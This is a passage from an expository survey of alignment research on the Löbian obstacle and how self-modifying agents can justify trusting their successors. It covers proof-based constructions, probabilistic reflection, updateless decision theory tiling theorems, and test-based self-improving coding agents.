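$$\psi(n) \rightarrow \big(\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi\big),$$

where ψ(n) again means "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Each theory can confirm ψ(n) for its own n and so use the next one's theorems, but shifting all the indices at once would require ψ(n) for every n, which T₀ cannot prove. An agent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and no agent in the line ever has a theory weaker than PA.

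The drawback is that the agent falsely believes ZFC is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that if ψ(n) were true for every n, the shift would work and lead to a contradiction. So T₀ also proves that ψ(n) is false for some n, which would make ZFC inconsistent. Fallenstein therefore calls the theories consistent but unsound.

The waterfall is also subject to the procrastination paradox, because the agent believes that its future self will achieve the goal and so puts it off forever. The false belief that the chain of trust breaks at some n probably contributes, since an agent that holds it can expect the descendant at that point to stop delegating and press the button, although no such descendant exists. Fallenstein's consistency waterfall, a sequence of sound theories, removes both the false belief and the paradox by limiting the statements on which an agent trusts its successor.

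### An unknown number of steps

The 2013 paper's other construction, which is Fallenstein's idea, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. Its original name was parametric polymorphism, and researchers later renamed it model polymorphism. It adds to a base theory such as PA a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, but the theory contains no information about which one. The new axioms are

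$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi[\kappa-1]\big),$$

where φ[κ−1] is the formula φ with κ − 1 written in place of κ. If the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

We can show by induction on κ that these axioms are consistent. If κ is 0, they are trivially true, since they apply only when κ is positive. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 5. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, which is all the new axioms require when κ is 6. So they are true for 6, and by the same argument for every whole number.

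The agent acts only if it can prove that its action is safe for κ steps. Its successor does the same, and from the successor's proof the agent can conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent's own step brings the total to κ. Because κ could be any number, the designers can conclude that the line of agents stays safe for any number of steps. Fallenstein and Kumar's self-updating operating system uses the same trick, with a count of cardinals in place of κ.

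It is hard to say what κ would mean to the robot, because nothing in the workshop corresponds to it. The robot would hold a belief about a number that its designers introduced only to make a proof work. The construction shows that the Löbian obstacle is not absolute, but it does not plausibly explain why the robot should trust itself.

### Acting on what is provable

Weaver looked instead at what the agent needs its theorems for. Suppose an AI may take an action only after proving that the action is safe. Weaver's simplest proposal is to let it also act after proving that the action is provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. In the theorem prover example, let A be the lemma on the display, and suppose the AI can prove that A implies that action X is safe. It can then prove that this implication is provable. Since it already knows that A is provable, it can prove that X is provably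 safe, so it takes action X.

The AI acts as if it had concluded that X is safe, but it never draws that conclusion, so the proposal does not conflict with Löb's theorem. The designers have a good reason to allow this, since they believe that whatever PA proves is true.

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both thought of the same problem with the proposal. Suppose the theorem prover also uses the relaxed standard, and displays a statement once it has proved it, proved it provable, proved it provably provable, and so on. When A appears, the AI knows only that A is provable at *some* number of levels. The proposal gives it a rule for each particular number of levels, but no rule for an unknown number. The AI could use A as a lemma if the prover also displayed the number, but without it the AI still cannot trust a system that reasons just as it does.

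Deleting every "it is provable that" would produce false statements. PA can prove that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1, which is a version of Gödel's theorem. Removing "it proves" from both halves gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### The thesis advisor's theorem

Fallenstein argues that the AI may be right to reject a statement that comes without a number. In the parable of the thesis advisor, a young mathematician quotes a surprising theorem she heard from her advisor. She has carefully established that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning and states only theorems the advisor has proved. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back forever, since their world has no beginning. Each of them counts the previous advisor's word as a proof, so infinitely many people have "proved" the theorem without anyone ever deriving it.

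A sound method of trust has to rule this out, so Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease along the chain and reach zero at the person who proved the theorem. In Weaver's proposal, the number of levels decreases in this way. If a theorem prover relies on another prover's display of A with the number 1584, it can display A only with the number 1585 or higher. Anyone who follows the chain back 1585 links will find the prover that proved A directly. All the provers can use the same theory, so none of them loses mathematical strength along the chain.

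Fallenstein guessed, without a formal proof, that the chain must also end if the advisors' theories get weaker from one to the next. Łełyk and Walsh's result about 2-consistency implies this for sound theories that trust each other on every statement, at least if a computer can list the theories. But the chain need not end under narrower kinds of trust. In the consistency waterfall, the theories get weaker forever.

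Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinite worlds, which cause other trouble too. Fallenstein agreed that the real world is probably finite, but answered that ordinary mathematics can describe an infinite one. An agent that can reason about infinite worlds can therefore reason about the advisors. If its rules of trust allow the advisors to "prove" 0 = 1, somebody can turn this scenario into a formal contradiction in the agent's own theory. This is a good answer for an agent that reasons by proof, because a single contradiction lets it prove any statement.

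One commenter proposed to fix the chain by starting it with an advisor who states only theorems of a fixed theory. Each later advisor could then take the previous one's reliability as an axiom. The commenter recognised that this works only for trust in ancestors. An agent that builds successors has to trust its descendants, through an unlimited number of generations.

### Letting the other system act

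The theorem prover on the bench only supplies statements, but an agent that builds a successor has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make, which Weaver considers much harder. One answer in the paper is to forbid the second machine to act, so that it only proves theorems for the first. For self-modification, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. But the workshop robot would then need to know which of the things it builds count as machines that act, and the naturalistic principle rules out treating such machines specially.

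Weaver's fuller proposal replaces provability with assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in a particular theory. Any statement A implies that A is assertible, but the reverse implication is not an axiom. The logic also drops the rule that every statement is either true or false, because that rule would lead to a contradiction. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and the agent may act on any assertible statement. This covers some cases that the simple proposal misses, such as when an agent has proved "either A is true or A is provable". The agent can then conclude that A is assertible in either case and act on it.

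The levels remain, however, because "it is assertible that A is assertible" does not imply that A is assertible. Weaver uses this in a scheme for delegating action. The first agent may act only if it can prove that its goal is assertible at κ₁ levels, the second only if it can prove this at κ₂ levels, and so on. Each κ is one less than the one before it, because an agent needs exactly one extra level to approve the next agent.

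No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can go down by one forever. Weaver's axioms are still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and large enough ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection. But the count never reaches zero, so it does not lead back to anyone who did the work. Weaver's argument does not require an agent to do more than switch on the next one, and if every agent does only that, no one presses the button. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard one.

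The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the difficulty disappears once one allows beliefs outside the logic. An agent that uses a logic at all must already believe that the logic is sound, and this belief covers proofs from any source. This is a fair description of the designers, and it would let the AI use a lemma from a prover that works strictly in PA. It helps less when an agent must decide whether to trust its own copy, because the copy acts on both the logic and the outside belief, while the agent's belief is only about the logic.

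### Imitation, notebooks and suicide

Even the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism left researchers dissatisfied. In *Vingean reflection open problems*, written after a MIRI workshop that summer, Demski tried to identify what was missing. The post describes three harder tests, which Demski credits to discussions among the participants.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computing. It sees a copy of itself in the same situation take action *a*, and it can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. Taking *a* as well would save time. Model polymorphism does not allow this, because it lets the agent trust a copy's future decisions but not a copy's choice in the decision the agent faces now. A waterfall agent could imitate its own successor, if the two existed at the same time, but not an exact copy of itself. Weaver's simple proposal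 also fails, since the agent cannot learn from watching the copy how many levels of provability were involved.

One commenter thought that agents should *not* pass this test. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor tells an agent that it is about to take action *a*. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that *a* is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, but the same would have happened with any other action. The commenter wanted some version of the agent to have checked every decision. In response, Demski added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or relied on a chain of copies that starts with one that did. This is the same lesson as in the thesis advisors example. The condition makes the test fair but harder, because the agent now has to establish how the copy reached its decision.

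The notebook problem is about trusting one's past self. An agent that is running out of memory proves a statement and writes it in a notebook. When it needs the statement a week later, it knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. Weaver's simple proposal handles this, because reading the notebook adds one level and the agent ignores levels when it acts. A designer could also program the agent to believe its memory, but a reader of Fallenstein's post pointed out that somebody could build an AI with the same source code and put "2 + 2 = 5" in its memory. The agent has to know that it wrote the notebook itself, and the logic doesn't cover that question about the physical world.

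The AI suicide problem is that an agent required to prove it will be safe in future, and unable to do so, has a reason to destroy itself. Waterfall agents can avoid this by turning into a slightly different successor, but they want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. The test is whether an agent can trust itself, unchanged. Model polymorphism passes, although Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit because the agent still wants its successor to be different, and the passage of time happens to bring about the difference it wants. Demski did not know how to turn this objection into a stricter test.

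The table gives Demski's verdicts, with a dash where the post has none for that particular design.

| Design | Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Imitation | Notebook | AI suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | avoids it | fails | fails | – | fails |
| Consistency waterfall | avoids it | avoids it | fails | – | fails |
| Model polymorphism | avoids it | avoids it | fails | – | passes |
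| Weaver's simple proposal | fails | – | fails | passes | – |

### Proving that there will be a proof

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets an agent to accept itself by changing what it has to prove. It uses a puzzle in which a program is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that starts with it.

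A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design accepts the chocolate and any successor it can prove is good. To accept itself, this design would have to prove that every provably good program is good. A program that refuses the chocolate is not good, so the design would have to prove that no proof of that program's goodness exists. It would therefore have to prove that its own theory is consistent, and this requirement is the Löbian obstacle.

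Payor's change is to add one box to the definition:

$$good_{new}(X) \;\leftrightarrow\; X \text{ accepts the chocolate} \;\land\; \forall Y\,\big(X \text{ accepts } Y \rightarrow \Box\, good_{new}(Y)\big)$$

The revised program accepts Y if it can prove that Y is good in the new sense. To accept itself, it now has to prove that every program it can prove good is provably good, which is trivially true. This shows that there will be a proof of safety for each successor, rather than showing in advance that all successors will be safe. Anyone who believes the theory is sound can then conclude that the whole chain accepts the chocolate. The revised program also accepts the original design as a successor, along with everything the original would have accepted.

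The word "and" in the definition is essential. Suppose we instead called a program for the button agent good if it presses the button *or* hands over to a provably good successor. A program that always waits and hands over to itself is then good if it is provably good. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provably good, although it never presses the button. So Payor's method suits goals that must be met at every step, such as accepting the chocolate, but does not extend in this simple way to goals that only have to be met eventually.

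On his website, Payor describes the result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. This is roughly what the AI suicide problem requires, and model polymorphism could already do it, though it uses the mysterious number κ. The imitation and notebook problems remain unsolved. If the revised program observes that a copy has accepted Y, it can prove that Y is provably good, but its rule requires a proof that Y is good. For the same reason, it rejects a successor that looks for proofs that a proof of goodness exists. Payor calls the method "quite brittle", since it worked only because there was room for one more box just before another search for proofs. Letting the program nest proofs to any depth might help, but Payor expects that to cause other difficulties.

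## Trust based on probability or testing instead of proof

In the imitation and notebook problems, the copy, the notebook and the theorem prover never malfunction. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that any real prover has some tiny chance of error, so the AI cannot strictly prove that a statement on the display is provable. The reader thought this would ruin both the Löbian argument and Weaver's way around it.

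Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would need probabilities here, but replied that nobody really understood how to assign them to logical statements, whereas researchers understood deductive logic very well. The problems might disappear in a probabilistic setting, though Fallenstein saw no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. An AI would also probably still use logic to reason about another AI's source code, and use probabilities only for the link to the physical world, where processors fail and the code may not be what it seems. The workshop robot might be 98 per cent sure that a second robot runs the code it has read, but it would still need a reason to trust that code. If it looks for a proof, it runs into the Löbian obstacle again.

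Another reader suggested giving every imported statement a probability that drops with each link in the chain, until somebody needs the statement badly enough to check it. This would solve the problem of the thesis advisors. If each advisor is 1 per cent less confident than the previous one, about 37 per cent of the original confidence is left after a hundred links, and none is left if the chain is endless.

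### Is self-modification a separate problem?

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the problem deserves special attention. He imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. If A considers building an agent B, the value of a world that contains B is one more quantity to estimate. A will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it, so A will weigh B's existence correctly. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can hand it over to such an AI.

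One objection is that a long line of successors needs extreme confidence at every step. Christiano answers that the line may be short, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so one should think of tens of rewrites, not billions. Another objection is that an AI whose designers left out some valid pattern of reasoning would build successors that also lack it. Christiano expects any effective reasoner to pick up whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. He points out that people trust themselves because of their track record, not because of an axiom, and that they treat their own judgement much like a wise colleague's, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

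Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could have agreed with Christiano about the role of logic, since they offered their 2013 formalism as a model of self-modification and left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should decide. The disagreement is over how much Christiano's starting assumption takes for granted. If B thinks faster than A, A must estimate the results of calculations it has not done in order to estimate B's value, and an agent that can already do this well has solved most of the problem. Christiano grants that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence.

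### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Using probabilities removes one difficulty. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A proof-based agent cannot prove "if F is provable, then F". A probabilistic agent can disprove F and knows that the probabilities of F and not-F add to 1, so it can prove that F's probability is below 90 per cent. It can then prove "if F has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then F", since the first half is false. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the agent could also prove F, which it has just disproved.

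An agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities still has to avoid paradox. Take the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". If the agent gives it 30 per cent, the sentence is false, and if it gives it 29 per cent, the sentence is true. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way to live with such sentences. Their scheme requires, for every statement φ and all fractions a and b,

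$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1,$$

where the P inside the brackets is the agent's own name for its probabilities. The agent knows each of its probabilities to any precision short of perfect. It gives the troublesome sentence 30 per cent, and is certain that the figure lies between 29.99 and 30.01, but does not know whether it falls just below 30. A fixed-point theorem shows that a consistent assignment of this kind exists.

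*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that announced the result, warned that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a version a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

The scheme also fails the procrastination paradox, and so does a later, related idea, the reflective oracle. This hypothetical device gives the probability that a program will produce a certain output, even if the program itself consults the device. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent in an endless line presses a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 that anyone presses at step 5 or after, it would also have to give one below 1 for step 6 or after. The agent at step 5 would then press, which would make the probability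 for step 5 or after equal to 1. The oracle must therefore always answer 1. Every agent may then wait, because a program that searches for a press that never comes runs forever and never produces an output that contradicts the oracle. Using probability instead of proof avoids the problem from Löb's theorem, but agents can still wrongly trust that a later one will act.

### Effective policies

Armstrong had not shown that any probabilistic agent tiles. In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport gave some first theorems in *Understanding Trust*, which they call mathematical sketches. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. An earlier moment, the trustor, trusts a later one, the trustee, if it would not prefer to modify the trustee given the chance. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications.

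A policy π is a table with one action for each observation, and the agent's memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying. Each such action a has a set mod(a) of table entries that it forces on the agent, and a harmless twin â that looks the same from outside. If a is soldering one's own circuits, â is a convincing pretence of soldering. One can therefore remove a self-modifying action a, taken at observation o, by the rule

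$$elim(\pi,o,a)(o') = \begin{cases} \hat{a} & \text{if } o'=o \\ a' & \text{if } (o',a') \in mod(a) \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the effective policy, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

Suppose the workshop robot makes two choices. In the morning it can wait, solder its circuits so that it will charge its battery in the evening, or pretend to solder. In the evening it can charge or tidy up. Charging is worth 3 more than tidying, and waving the soldering iron about subtracts 1. For the policy "solder in the morning, tidy in the evening", the rule replaces "solder" with "pretend" and "tidy" with "charge". No self-modifying action is left, so the effective policy is "pretend, then charge". The table gives all six policies.

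| Morning | Evening | Effective policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | tidy | wait, tidy | 5 |
| wait | charge | wait, charge | 8 |
| pretend | tidy | pretend, tidy | 4 |
| pretend | charge | pretend, charge | 7 |
| solder | tidy | pretend, charge | 7 |
| solder | charge | pretend, charge | 7 |

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, but committing to pay before the toss is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

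Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

Here u is utility and p is the agent's prior, its beliefs before any observation. The first theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is that the effective policy of any self-modifying policy π contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness, so eff(π) is just as good as π without self-modification. In the table, both policies that include soldering are worth 7, the same as pretending and then charging.

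Some assumption of fairness is unavoidable, since an environment could penalize agents for staying as they are. But the assumption excludes the Botworld game, where an agent that erases its program gets a different score from one that only behaves as if its program were empty.

Demski and his co-authors find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. A single calculation fixes the entire table, so no moment of the agent ever has to trust another. Powerful agents cannot work like this, because they have to do new thinking when they meet a new situation. The original version, UDT 1.0, fits the Vingean principle better because it chooses one entry at a time:

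$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a\in A_o} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

This agent is uncertain about its other entries, which can make it choose badly. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it always knows which press it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and one of each pays nothing. If it thinks the other press will be green with probability g, it expects 10g dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − g) dollars from pressing red, so it presses red whenever g is below one third.

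The same self-doubt can lead the robot to use the soldering iron. Let q be the probability the robot assigns to charging in the evening if it waits in the morning. Waiting is worth 5 + 3q and soldering is worth 7, so the robot solders if q is below two thirds. Anyone proving a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to explain why the robot would not doubt itself in this way.

The quickest solution is to assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. A theorem follows in a few lines, but the three authors reject this as an explanation of trust, since the agent then trusts itself only because it believes, without justification, that its decisions are good.

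### An agent that knows its own rule

Their main theorem replaces that belief with five assumptions under which UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes exactly one entry, for a different observation, and cannot install another self-modifying action.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that the policy already contains the entry in question.
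- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent leaves its second action to a rule that looks for the best pair of actions. It expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name now.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for one observation alone is still best when it also chooses the other action well.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that is.

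By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth 7, the same as pretending to solder when the robot is going to charge anyway. This cannot exceed 8, the value of the best pair of actions, "wait, charge". By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects to get at least 8 if it waits and then takes the evening action chosen by the search for the best pair. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 would pick the same action as that search when looking at the evening alone. The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it can drop this condition and conclude that waiting is worth at least 8. It therefore does not solder, and the assumptions together have raised q to 1.

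The general proof doesn't require the agent to know which action it will take later, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent must know, or overestimate, how good that action will be. The authors compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle. They also acknowledge that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself, because the proof puts expectations inside other expectations. The 2013 reflection scheme could make such reasoning consistent, but no computer could carry it out.

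They call the limits on self-modification severe and expect to loosen them, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to infinitely many entries was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

The agent is also only partly embedded. Its modifications change entries in a table rather than physical code, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification, and every modification is certain to work. The model cannot represent accidents such as a slip of the soldering iron or a falling crate, which the 2014 model represented with a star. A table of actions also cannot represent a faster processor, which improves the robot by helping it find actions it could not have worked out in advance. So the theorem gives the robot a reason not to modify itself, but no way to decide when to accept a real improvement.

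### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

If an agent knows the value of a choice it has not yet made, it in effect has the result of a calculation it has not yet done. A more realistic theory has to handle logical uncertainty, which is the agent's uncertainty about calculations it has not finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, even about digits of π so far out that no computer will ever reach them. One standard argument for the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets on which that person is certain to lose money. But this argument assumes the bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the person's beliefs.

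Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, only requires beliefs to withstand bookmakers whose strategies are easy to describe and compute. These beliefs resemble market prices for sentences and change as the system computes more. A logical inductor also has well-behaved beliefs about its own beliefs, which the main theorem requires. But Demski and his co-authors explain that nobody has combined logical induction with a satisfactory version of UDT.

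One problem with UDT is that it acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, which for a logical inductor can be almost anything. Ideally, the agent would use what it has since computed whenever that helps. A variant of the $10 game illustrates this. The coin has an unknown bias, and the player first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the player would do after seeing those same tosses, the player should use them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the player might have seen, the player should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair. Nobody has yet worked out how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking instead of tosses.

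Sentence length is also a problem. UDT compares what the agent would do under different observations, and for an agent that learns by thinking, an observation has to be its entire state of belief. A sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for pricing such long sentences, which turn each day's change in beliefs into an ordinary update on new evidence. These rules and a few more conditions are conjectured to give a tiling theorem, but this has not been proved.

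*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated follow-up, goes further by no longer requiring the agent to know the value of its future choice from the start. If the agent misjudges that value by ε, its preference for self-modification can be off by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof do not magnify the error. For an agent that learns from repeated trials, the average error shrinks to zero. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though it can try the pretended version of each self-modification instead of the real one. The agent can still make occasional mistakes even as its average error tends to zero, and one irreversible rewrite may be enough to ruin it.

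Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe an attempt to improve the theorems using Garrabrant's idea of letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he started over several times. He has since given decision theory a lower priority, according to his MATS mentor page, *Abram Demski*. He now studies two logical inductors that update on evidence in the usual way, one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.

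### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles avoid unfinished calculations by assuming unlimited computing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. An agent can therefore include itself in its hypotheses. The paper applies this to an agent that predicts its own behaviour, giving it consistent beliefs about its own policy. A computer can approximate all this more and more closely, but it can never calculate how close the approximation is.

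The earlier design, Self-AIXI, uses separate models to learn about its own policy and its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that Self-AIXI therefore does not see itself as part of its environment. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) replaces the two models with one that predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations, but finds that this makes surprisingly little difference. With reflective oracles, the separate and merged models agree up to a constant factor, so an agent that starts with two models can still learn that it is embedded.

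An agent that predicts its own actions can handle cases that AIXI cannot. Wyeth's example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. The self-predicting agent can learn that it does not do what it planned there.

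But an agent that might not follow its own plans can also be too cautious. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a second island and is an excellent swimmer, but would much rather stay put than drown. It should jump in and swim. If it is unsure whether it would swim or let itself sink, it may never jump, and never learn that it would have swum. The same self-doubt made the UDT robot solder its circuits. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by its present rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it never takes, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

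Even a repaired theorem would leave out much of self-improvement. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that it is unclear how a computationally unbounded agent would treat self-improvement. An agent that can already compute without limit would gain little from a faster processor.

### Testing the rewrite

Some recent programs are named after the Gödel machine but test their rewrites instead of proving them good. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps a family tree of versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. With the Darwin machine's method, the correlation was only 0.29 on one set of tasks. Their program instead scores a version by the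 results of all its descendants so far, which raised the correlation to 0.78. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it reached 56.7 per cent in 517 processor-hours, while the Darwin machine reached 53.3 per cent in 1,231. On the full set of 500 tasks, a longer run raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The program rewrites only the code and prompts around a language model, whose weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect forecast of descendants' success would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices, but they assume that the agent can repeat its tests under the same conditions and that only the final version matters, and an agent that is part of the world it changes can't rely on either assumption.

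Amin argues for going back to proofs. Decades ago, programmers built languages that could rewrite their own interpreters, then retreated to safer tools because nobody could check the rewrites. She thinks that proof checkers now work at scale and that language models can now propose a change together with its proof. In her tower of interpreters, even the rules for accepting changes can change, but only if the checker one level up approves. She requires old behaviour to survive, which protects against a rewrite that breaks something, but her checker leaves it to whoever proposes the change to judge whether the new behaviour is any good.
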